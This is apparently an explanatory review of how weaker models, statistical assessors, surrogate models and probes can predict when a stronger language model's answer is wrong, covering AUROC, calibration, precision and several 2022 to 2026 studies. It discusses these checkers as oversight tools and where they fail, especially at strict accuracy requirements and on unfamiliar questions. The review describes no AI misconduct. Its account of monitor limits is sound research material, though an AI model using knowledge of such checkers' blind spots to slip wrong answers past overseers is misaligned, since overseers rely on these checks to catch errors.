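# Can a weaker AI model predict when a stronger model's answer is wrong?

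## What does it mean for one model to predict another's errors?

Cross-model error prediction is the use of one AI model to estimate whether another model's answer is correct. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write right and wrong answers in much the same fluent prose, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer needs some outside signal, which a second model can provide. The second model can be the stronger of the two, but people who work on AI safety worry more about cases where the model being judged (the target model) is stronger than any model its overseers trust or can afford to run on every answer. Commercial model routers mostly address the reverse case, predicting when a cheap model will fail so that an expensive one can take the question instead.

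In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which answers a much larger model, Llama3-70B, got wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answers about 78% of the test correctly. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B further on records of what eight models, including Llama3-70B, had got right and wrong. Then they showed it new questions, each with Llama's name and written response, and asked whether the response was correct. They took the probability it put on "yes" as its estimate that the response was correct.

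Its verdicts were right 82% of the time, compared with about 78% for a checker that approved every response. A more informative measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect checker scores 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.849, while Llama3-70B, judging its own answers without that extra training, scored 0.584.

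Qwen3-8B belongs to a later generation than its target, so the difference in size exaggerates the difference in ability. But the set-up also works on recent models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter checker on answers from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and five other models, and it scored 0.862 on those models' answers to questions it had not been trained on.

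### What the predictor gets to read

The difficulty of predicting a model's errors depends heavily on what the predictor receives. If it receives only the question, it can only estimate whether the target tends to get that kind of question wrong. Xiao and colleagues write this as P(c | q), the probability of a correct answer c given the question q. This kind of predictor is called an assessor, a term that José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues introduced in 2022. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) stress that an assessor makes its forecast before the target produces any output, so an operator can withhold the question from the target. A surrogate is a closely related kind of predictor. It is a second model that tries the question itself, and its own uncertainty is used as an estimate of the target's.

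A predictor that reads the target's answer as well as the question is called a verifier, or in many papers a judge. On a multiple-choice exam, the answer may be a single letter, r̂, and the estimate becomes P(c | q, r̂). The predictor can then compare the answer with what it knows about the subject. In the exam experiments, seeing the letter raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the predictor that had learned from eight models' records, and by 4 points for predictors that had learned from one model's record.

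The verifier may also be given the target's full written response r, in which case it estimates P(c | q, r̂, r). It may be given critiques by other models, or evidence such as retrieved documents and the output of test programs. How much the extra text helps varies with the task. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, fitted a deliberately crude classifier to surface features such as hedging words, length and the density of digits. On scientific programming problems given to Llama 3.1-70B, its AUROC was 0.543 with the question text alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.858 with the target's attempt added. For GPT-4o on a harder version of MMLU, adding the attempt raised the AUROC only from 0.635 to 0.657.

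A predictor that never reads the answer cannot be misled by a persuasive one, which is partly why *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, bars them from using the target's output. But this means an assessor cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Hayes and colleagues used this limitation to test what their checker had learned. They kept only the 397 test questions that some target models got right and others got wrong. A predictor that sees only the question must give every response to it the same score, so it would score 0.5 within these questions. Their checker averaged 0.726, which shows that it does use the answers, though the gap between this and its overall 0.86 suggests that a fair part of the overall score comes from recognising hard questions.

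In all these settings, "without internals" applies only to the target. The predictor may not inspect the target's weights (its parameters) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), but researchers may inspect the predictor's own internals. Hayes and colleagues used a small classifier on their checker's activations, which scored 0.878 on a validation set where the checker's ordinary output scored 0.859.

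### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a checker reads five answers and gives each an error score, its estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The answers scored 0.9 and 0.4 are wrong, and the other three are correct.

To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. If the checker flags everything above 0.5, it flags one of the two wrong answers, for a catch rate of 50%, and one of the three correct answers, for a false-alarm rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the catch rate to 100% without raising the false-alarm rate in this small example, but usually it raises both. Papers use different names for these rates. *Variation in Verification* (2025), for example, treats "correct" as the positive result, so its true negative rate is the catch rate.

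AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one wrong and one correct answer, in which the wrong answer has the higher score. Two wrong and three correct answers make six such pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, and in the sixth, a wrong answer at 0.4 scores below a correct one at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration is how closely the error scores match the actual error rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred answers with an error score of 0.2 will be wrong. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping predictions into bands and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. In the exam case, it was 0.025 for the Qwen checker and 0.200 for Llama's judgement of its own answers.

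The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between each error score and the truth, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Lower is better. The five scores above give (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01)/5 = 0.156, while always guessing 0.4, the actual share of wrong answers, would give 0.24. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that if a share q of the answers is correct, always guessing the average error rate scores q(1 − q), which depends on the target. That guess scores 0.21 on a target with 70% accuracy and 0.03 on one with 97%, so a low Brier score on a strong target may reflect no skill.

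Selective accuracy is the target's accuracy on the answers that remain after the operator withholds the most doubtful ones. In the toy example, the target starts at 60%. Withholding the most doubtful answer raises this to 75%, but withholding the next one lowers it to 67%, because that answer was correct. In a realistic case from Hayes and colleagues, 55% of 1,006 responses to medical and scientific benchmarks were correct. Their checker rated 27% of the responses at least 90% likely to be correct, and about 96% of those were. These figures imply that passing only those responses also withheld more than half of all the correct ones.

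### The same checker on a better target

None of these measures directly gives the share of flags that are right, which is what a person reading them will care about. Statisticians call this share precision, or positive predictive value. It depends on both the checker and how often the target errs. Suppose a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% is run on 1,000 answers from each of two targets.

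| | Target 70% accurate | Target 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Correct answers flagged | 70 | 97 |
| All flags | 310 | 121 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 20% |
| Accuracy of unflagged answers | 91.3% | 99.3% |

The checker has not got worse. Its two rates are the same in both columns, and if wrong and correct answers keep the same spread of scores, its AUROC is the same too. There are simply far more correct answers for it to be mistaken about. With C for the catch rate, F for the false-alarm rate and e for the target's error rate, the share of flags that are right is

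$$\frac{C\,e}{C\,e + F\,(1-e)}$$

To get back to 77% on the better target with the same catch rate, the checker would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.7%. The example also favors the checker, because it assumes that a stronger model's mistakes are no harder to spot.

How often a detector's flags are right depends partly on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for invented references in bibliographies, estimates that 1 to 5% of entries are invented in realistic use. At 2%, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, which is about 24 false alarms for each invented reference it finds. When errors are common, even a mediocre detector's flags can be mostly right. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 whose flags were right 85% of the time, because three in four answers in the test set were wrong.

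Statisticians have argued over whether this makes AUROC a bad measure. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC curves can mislead readers when one class is rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the curves because chance performance always gives an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the mix of classes. The two positions are compatible. AUROC suits comparisons between checkers whose targets differ in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of a reviewer's time will go to false alarms. Estimating that requires the error rate in actual use, which is seldom known precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates.

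### Flagging an answer is not overruling it

A checker can usefully rank answers by their risk of being wrong without accurately estimating that risk. Hayes and colleagues asked target models to state their own confidence and got an AUROC of 0.610 with a calibration error of 0.299. Platt scaling, a standard correction that maps stated confidence onto observed accuracy along a smooth curve, reduced the calibration error to 0.034. The AUROC stayed at 0.610 because the correction changed the confidence values but not their order.

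A checker can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checker that always states the average success rate. It lacks what the paper calls sharpness, meaning scores that are often close to 0 or 1.

Ranking answers by their risk of error is enough for a reviewer who has time to read fifty and wants the fifty most likely to be wrong. Deciding whether an answer is safe to release unread requires a probability, because it means weighing the chance of an error against the cost of a review. Kiyani and colleagues show that with a calibrated checker, the best policy is to accept answers that score above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one, and run a stronger check on those in between.

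Overruling the target requires much more of a checker than predicting the target's errors. If the checker replaced every answer it flagged from the target with 97% accuracy, it would spoil 97 correct answers and repair at most 24 wrong ones, so accuracy would drop to 89.7% at best. The same flags are still valuable to a human expert, who can find 24 of the 30 errors by reading 121 answers instead of 1,000. With the 70% accurate target, overruling could raise accuracy, but only if the checker corrected more than 70 of the 240 errors it catches.

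Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested when one model's answer should replace another's, using 150 competition mathematics questions. Each of three open models first answered by majority vote over 16 attempts. A helper model then made eight attempts, and its answer replaced the vote if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The paper calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. The gain in accuracy is therefore rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. When five or six matching attempts were enough to replace the vote, using the weakest model as helper lowered the accuracy of both stronger models. Across all pairings with a less accurate helper, requiring seven or eight matching attempts produced slightly more rescues than regressions, but the evidence is limited because helpers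 with eight matching attempts changed the vote on only two distinct questions.

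## Can failure be predicted from the question alone?

An assessor never sees an answer, so what it learns about a target's weak spots has to come from past results, either the target's own or those of similar models. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, define an assessor as an estimate of the conditional probability

$$\hat p(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

Here μ is the instance (for a language model, one prompt), π is a profile of the system that will receive it, and r is the measured result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training data are evaluation records ⟨π, μ, r⟩. Any benchmark run produces thousands of these, and developers usually collapse them into one average. Training looks for the classifier with the smallest total loss over the records,

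$$\sum_{(\pi,\mu,r)} \ell\big(\hat p(r=1 \mid \pi,\mu),\; r\big)$$

where the loss ℓ grows as the predicted probability moves away from the result.

The profile can contain anything the operator knows before asking the question, such as the model's name, its number of parameters or its results on a few other questions. An assessor for a single target needs no profile, so its estimate reduces to P(c | q) from the previous section. The definition doesn't require the assessor to be able to answer the question. Most of the assessors below are small statistical classifiers that can't answer questions at all, so the capability gap between them and their targets is about as wide as possible.

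### A random forest that predicted GPT-3

Zhou and colleagues tried the idea on data wrangling, which involves putting spreadsheet entries into a common format. A typical prompt shows a few dates with their conversions and then a new date to convert. The records came from 119 such tasks, covering dates, email addresses, names, phone numbers and similar data. Four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 Google models had attempted them.

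The assessor was a random forest, which averaged the votes of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts a prompt through a series of simple tests. The inputs were 54 yes-or-no features of every string in the prompt, such as whether the string contains digits or an @ sign, and facts about the target, such as its size. One prediction takes about 1,450 comparisons, which is negligible compared with the computation in a single pass through the largest GPT-3. The researchers trained the forest on 194,000 records and tested it on 38,000, keeping all versions of a question in the same set.

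On Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter model, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.944 for Davinci's own confidence (the probability it assigned to its output). The forest's Brier score was also somewhat worse, at 0.125 against 0.096, and about half of that difference came from poorer calibration.

The researchers then tested a reject rule on all four GPT-3 sizes together. The rule skipped any prompt that the forest gave less than a 1% chance of success. It rejected 5,340 prompts, about 22% of the total. Of these, 5,114 would have failed and 226 would have been answered correctly. In the terms of the previous section, the catch rate was 46%, the false-alarm rate was under 2%, and 96% of the flags were right.

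These results are good for such a crude classifier, but it was miscalibrated. The forest gave every rejected prompt less than a 1% chance of success, yet the targets succeeded on 4.2% of them. An operator who took the threshold literally would therefore lose at least four times as many correct answers as expected.

### How much of the score came from the prompt format?

The GPT-3 prompts contained 0 to 10 worked examples, and the number made a large difference to accuracy. Davinci's accuracy was 56% with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten. Zhou and colleagues don't report a separate figure for prompts without examples, but accuracy on those must have been close to zero. Davinci's average over the different numbers of examples was 69%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is too wide a spread for results that all fall between 56% and 90%. Accuracy near zero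 is plausible because a prompt with no examples may not show what output the user wants. The largest Google model followed the same pattern, getting 78% right with three examples but averaging only 57% over prompts with zero to three.

An assessor could therefore do well by just counting examples. If Davinci's accuracy started near zero and climbed smoothly through the reported points, and each number of examples was equally common in the test, a predictor that used only the number of examples would have an AUROC of roughly 0.76. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that prompt format could account for more than half the gap between guessing and the forest's 0.917.

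The researchers compared forests with and without the number of examples as an explicit input, and found little difference. The comparison is inconclusive because a prompt with more examples fills in more of the forest's other inputs, so the forest can recover the number from those. The reject rule has the same weakness. About 2,200 prompts in the GPT-3 test set, or one in eleven, had no examples. If all four models failed on nearly all of them, these prompts could account for as much as two-fifths of the rejections.

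The forest did learn more than the number of examples in the prompt, since counting examples can't produce a score of 0.917. The comparison with Davinci's own confidence also remains fair, because Davinci's score benefited from the same mixture of prompts. But the forest would probably score lower for a user who always supplies four examples, because those prompts vary much less in difficulty. Every assessor's AUROC depends on how varied the test is, and mixing very easy and very hard prompts raises it.

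### Predicting a new model from a hundred questions

Zhou and colleagues left open whether assessors would work on other tasks. An assessor for one target also needs thousands of that target's results, which is impractical when developers replace their models every few months. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, instead trained a generic assessor on the full records of older models. They gave each model a profile π, a list of which questions it passed and failed in a small reference set. To predict a new model's result on a new question, the assessor needs only that model's results on the reference questions and an embedding of the new question, a list of numbers that encodes the text's meaning. The benefit of adding reference questions levelled off at around 100.

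One of the two tests involved a jump in capability. The researchers assembled 37,529 questions from 22 datasets on different kinds of reasoning and ran 14 OpenAI models on them. They built the assessor from the results of GPT-3.5 and older models, then used it to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. The other test used 30 models from many developers and held out those made by Anthropic and Meta.

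On familiar kinds of questions, the generic assessor did only slightly worse than assessors trained on the new model's own results. In the GPT-4 test, it used GPT-4's results on 100 questions, compared with about 26,000 for those assessors. In almost every case, the generic assessor also matched or beat two simpler methods, one using only the new model's 100 results and the other using only the pooled records of the older models. A random set of reference questions did about as well as sets chosen by clustering or factor analysis. The researchers measured only AUROC, which doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated.

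When the researchers withheld whole categories of questions from training, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, AUROC on those categories was generally much lower. On some categories, even the assessors trained on the new model's full results did poorly. On arithmetic, a version with randomly chosen reference questions scored below 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two explanations. Embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard in general, or language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Better descriptions of the questions would solve the first problem but not the second.

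### PredictaBoard and the cost of high standards

For their PredictaBoard benchmark, Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 ordinary assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three standard classifiers. The researchers trained and tested the assessors on a single exam, MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMLU.

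Most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best reached around 0.7. The predicted probabilities were little better. The best pairs reached a Winkler score of about 0.15, on a scale that adjusts the Brier score so that always stating the target's average accuracy earns 0 and perfect prediction earns 1. The researchers also trained small language models as assessors, but these did worse than the simple classifiers. People may not be much better at predicting failure. The PredictaBoard paper cites an online forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which human players predicted whether GPT-4 would succeed only slightly better than by guessing.

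The gap between this result and the 0.917 from 2022 is large, and the test itself probably explains part of it. Questions from one exam look much alike, so an assessor can't rely on spotting prompt formats that the model almost always fails on, and has to tell a hard chemistry question from an easier one by its wording.

PredictaBoard's main measure is the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the target's accuracy on the questions it still answers against the share of questions withheld. The curve starts at the target's ordinary accuracy and rises if the assessor predicts errors better than chance. An operator who needs 90% accuracy, for example, can read off the share of questions the target may still answer. PredictaBoard calls this share the predictably valid region.

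Models score higher on this measure if they are predictable as well as accurate. In an invented example from the paper, a system with 66% accuracy scores lower than one with 50%, because an assessor can predict the second system's failures much more reliably. Ranking models only by how well assessors predict their failures would not work, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

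The best model in the collection answered about 75% of the exam correctly. When the required accuracy was 80%, the best pairs could still answer a good share of the questions. At 90% that share dropped sharply, and above 95% every pair could answer almost none. This is discouraging for safety, because operators tend to most want to foresee failure in the settings with the strictest requirements.

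The predictably valid regions shrank further when the researchers applied the exam-trained assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 difficult reasoning questions. The pairs that did best on the exam were not the ones that did best on the new questions, so an operator could not have used the exam results to choose an assessor for other work.

### Rating what each question demands

Lexin Zhou, who led the GPT-3 study, returned to the problem with a larger group in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). They replaced embeddings with ratings of 18 demands that a question places on whoever answers it. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

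GPT-4o reads each question alongside a written rubric and rates each of its 18 demands from 0 to 5, where 5 also covers anything harder. Each step up is meant to cut the share of the human population who could answer by roughly a factor of ten. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which is low for multiple-choice questions and high for open-ended ones. A random forest then learns from these 19 numbers which questions a particular target model gets right.

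The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and trained separate assessors for 15 targets, from the early Babbage model to OpenAI's o1. They compared the demand ratings with a random forest that used embeddings and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. They tested all three on familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on entire withheld benchmarks. The table gives each assessor's average AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate targets.

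| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Random forest on embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned 8B Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model ranked questions equally well, but the ratings gave better-calibrated probabilities. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training on them took four seconds per target on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a data-center chip for the fine-tuned model.

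The more important differences are on new benchmarks, where the demand ratings kept most of their ranking ability and the embeddings lost all of it. This is fairly strong evidence for the first of the two explanations from 2024, that much of what had looked like inherent unpredictability came from poor descriptions of the questions. The comparison used GloVe, an old and simple type of embedding, but a better one might not have closed the gap. In the 2024 experiments, OpenAI's much newer embeddings often did worse than simple ones on unfamiliar questions.

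For some targets the embedding forest did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.398 on GPT-4o. The test design may be partly responsible. Withholding a hard benchmark leaves easier questions to train on, so an assessor that has learned little beyond the average success rate will overestimate success on that benchmark, and for the same reason it will underestimate success on an easy one. If the researchers pooled the predictions for all the withheld benchmarks before scoring them, the ranking would be partly reversed.

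The earlier caution about mixed tests also applies here. In the final version, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title, GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. Telling those two benchmarks apart is much easier than predicting which chemistry questions GPT-4o will get right. Recognising that an unfamiliar benchmark is hard is still useful, but an operator whose questions are all of one kind should expect a lower AUROC than the table suggests.

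### Stronger targets and weaker raters

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted whether strong models would answer correctly at least as well as they did for weak models. The AUROC was 0.786 for Babbage, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, and 0.853 for o1, which answered 84% correctly. But the reasoning models became much harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while the AUROC for the largest Llama, which doesn't reason at length before answering, fell only from 0.870 to 0.818.

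Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the best models mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. Those models succeeded fairly often even at the top level of the scales, so the training data contained few clear examples of their failures. Models have improved a lot since o1, so the same questions would now be even less useful for learning where the best ones fail. The researchers plan to extend the scales upwards, but someone will have to keep supplying questions that the newest models get wrong.

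The ratings come from a language model, so this is the closest of these experiments to a weaker model predicting a stronger one. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, well below o1, but its ratings were good enough to predict o1's errors. In the *Nature* version, ratings from a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreed less well with the consensus of human raters (0.74 on an agreement index, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o), but the resulting predictions were only moderately worse.

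GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 targets on familiar tasks, both for the predictor that used GPT-4o's ratings and for the embedding forest and the fine-tuned Llama, which did not. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was easiest to predict because its ratings partly reflect its own weaknesses.

### Shared difficulty, and what the question can't reveal

All of this works because difficulty is partly a property of the question. A simple version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, expresses this as

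$$P(r=1 \mid \pi, \mu) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta_\pi - d_\mu)}}$$

where θ is the ability of the system, d is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how quickly success falls off as difficulty rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a single difficulty value really governed every model, all models would find the same questions hardest. The records of weak models would then be enough to rank the questions for a strong one, and only the point at which it starts to fail would have to be measured afresh.

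Real models fit this pattern less neatly, but much of it still holds. Information about a target's model family added little to the 2022 forest's predictions, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the families largely solve the same problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Siska and colleagues, which found that different models' successes were correlated across questions in four benchmarks. In one of these benchmarks, questions with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success.

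Standard item response theory can't predict results on a new question, because it estimates difficulty from other models' answers to that question. An assessor avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from the question's text. The general scales split difficulty into separate demands. For example, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model has an estimated ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand about 2, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. On OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems where several demands reach 4 or 5, it gets 13.3%.

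Even a perfect estimate of difficulty can predict failure only to a limited extent, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score. Suppose a target answers with some randomness and succeeds 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% of the time on the other half. An assessor that assigned each question its true probability of success would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.74.

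In principle, this limit does not apply to a target model that always gives the same answer to the same question, but in practice, predicting its result on every question would require something close to running it.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues list several reasons why even a full description of a question's demands can't perfectly predict whether a model will answer correctly, including lucky guesses, the built-in randomness of reasoning models, and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. They suspect that guessing and the memorisation of test questions have quite large effects. A target that picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, but no one can tell from the questions which answers will be right.

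## Does a weak model's own uncertainty reveal a stronger model's errors?

An assessor that learns from evaluation records needs someone to collect and grade the target model's answers first. Using a weaker open model as a surrogate doesn't require these graded answers. If the surrogate is uncertain about a question, the question is probably hard, so a stronger model is more likely to get it wrong.

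### Lending Llama 2's confidence to GPT-4

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a natural measure of confidence. In late 2023, users could not see these probabilities for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so they could only ask the models how sure they were. When Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked GPT-4 this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, it gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values in total.

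They instead kept GPT-4's answer but took the confidence score from Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Both models answered each question, and the probability Llama 2 gave its own answer was used as the confidence score for GPT-4's. Llama 2 was not given GPT-4's answer and may have picked a different one. They tested this on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4 averaged 73.5% correct and Llama 2 58.8%.

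The researchers also mixed the two kinds of confidence:

$$C(x) = (1-\alpha)\,C_M(x) + \alpha\,C_S(x)$$

Here C_M is the main model's stated confidence on question x, C_S is the surrogate's probability, and α is the weight on the surrogate. For GPT-4, the best α was 0.4. Suppose GPT-4's stated confidence is 0.9 on two questions, and the surrogate, Llama 2, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The mixed scores are 0.86 and 0.70, so the second answer now ranks as more likely to be wrong.

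The paper's main measure, which it calls AUC, is not the AUROC. It is the target's selective accuracy averaged over every possible share of answers kept,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

where A(c) is the accuracy on the share c of answers with the highest confidence. Random scores leave the accuracy at 73.5% whatever the share, so the floor is 73.5 rather than 50. Even a perfect ranking can't reach 100, because the wrong answers have to come back in as the share grows. Given GPT-4's accuracy on each of the 12 sets, the ceiling works out at about 95.

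| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Average selective accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5 | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1 | 0.657 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, sampled repeatedly | 82.8 | 0.719 |
| Repeated sampling mixed with Llama 2's probability | 84.6 | 0.741 |

The rise from 80.5 to 84.6 came from two changes. Sampling GPT-4 five times per question and pooling the results gave 82.8, and using Llama 2 as a surrogate added the other 1.8 points. With a single sample from GPT-4, Llama 2 added 2.9 points.

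Llama 2's probability alone had an AUROC only slightly higher than that of GPT-4's stated confidence. Much of the benefit of combining the two came from breaking ties. When the researchers cut α to 0.001, so that Llama 2's probability did little except rank answers that GPT-4 had given the same confidence score, the average selective accuracy was still 83.0. A surrogate model would probably help less if the target model's stated confidence were more finely graded.

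Llama 2's probabilities were also poorly calibrated for GPT-4, with an expected calibration error of 0.242, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4's stated confidence. This is unsurprising, since Llama 2's probabilities at best reflect how often Llama 2 itself is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-4 scored 84% and Llama 2 only 52%, and the calibration error of Llama 2's probabilities rose to 0.395. Mixing Llama 2's probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence reduced the average calibration error to 0.123.

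### Why a worse model's doubts carry over

Shrivastava and colleagues explain the transfer by shared difficulty: the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Across questions, the correlation between GPT-4 being right and the larger Llama 2 being right was 0.39. The correlation was 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which answered only 47% correctly and was a somewhat worse surrogate. Mixing in its probabilities still kept about two-thirds of the gain in average selective accuracy that the larger Llama 2 had given.

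The results for individual subjects suggest that the surrogate is less useful when its accuracy is far below the stronger model's. In the three subjects where the two models' accuracies were within six points of each other (US foreign policy, computer security and college chemistry), Llama 2's probability had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78, higher than in any of the other nine. On TruthfulQA, where the gap was widest, the AUROC was below 0.55. This pattern is based on few errors, since GPT-4 got only 9% of the foreign policy questions wrong, and TruthfulQA is unusual because it consists of questions on which a model may be confidently mistaken.

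Like an assessor's forecast, the score ignores GPT-4's answer. If Llama 2 is 95% sure of B and GPT-4 picks C, GPT-4's answer still gets a confidence of 0.95, although at least one of the models must be wrong.

### Reading difficulty from the weak model's embeddings

A weak model may represent more about a question's difficulty than its answer probabilities show. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tried to extract this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. They first ran the strong model on a set of training questions and marked its answers. They then fed the same questions to a weaker open model, saved its embedding of each one, and trained the probe to predict from the embedding whether the strong model had been right. In its simplest form, such a probe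 is a logistic regression:

$$\hat p(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Here h(x) is the weak model's embedding of question x, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weak model never has to answer the question. Once the probe is trained, each prediction takes one pass of the weak model over the question, and the operator doesn't have to sample the strong model repeatedly.

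The study covered 15 open models as predictors, two black-box targets and six benchmarks. Probes using Llama3-8B embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.643 on MMLU. Withholding the answers that the probes rated most doubtful improved the targets' selective accuracy by up to 17.9%. The predictions were weaker on benchmarks that depend on reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The probes probably did well on TriviaQA because its questions mostly depend on a single fact, and an embedding may well encode how obscure that fact is. It is harder to tell from a question how a long chain of reasoning will go.

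Performance depended less on the predictor's size than on how closely the distinctions in its embeddings matched the strong model's successes and failures, which Zhu and colleagues call representational compatibility. Size also made little difference for other trained predictors. The smallest checker that Hayes and colleagues trained, with 0.8 billion parameters, matched the AUROC of their largest. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained detectors on the activations of seven open models as they read other models' text, and the area under the curve varied by only 2.3 percentage points across an eighteen-fold range of model sizes. So an operator choosing a predictor would do better to fit probes on several small models and compare them on held-out questions than to pick the largest model available.

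The probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another, as assessors usually do. Looking only at the question doesn't seem to make this inevitable. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained question-only probes on the target's own activations for trivia questions, and these transferred to quite different knowledge datasets. Weak-to-strong probes have to learn how one model's representation relates to another model's errors, and that relation may hold only for the kind of question they were trained on.

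The claims have become more modest over time. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, an earlier workshop paper by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), said that smaller models could predict a frontier model's correctness "with high accuracy". The 2026 paper recommends the probes as low-compute estimators for questions like those in the training set, which fits the results better. An AUROC of 0.643 on MMLU is lower than the roughly 0.7 that the best simple assessors in PredictaBoard reached on the harder version of that exam.

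### Surprise at the answer's tokens

We can detect some of the GPT-4 errors that Llama 2 missed by using the probability Llama 2 gives to GPT-4's answer instead of the probability it gives to its own. In the earlier example, Llama 2 would give at most 5% to C, GPT-4's answer, so that answer would look doubtful.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, extend this to answers of any length. They feed the question and the target's answer to a second model in a single pass and record the probability it gives to each token of the answer, given everything before that token. Cross-model perplexity is

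$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

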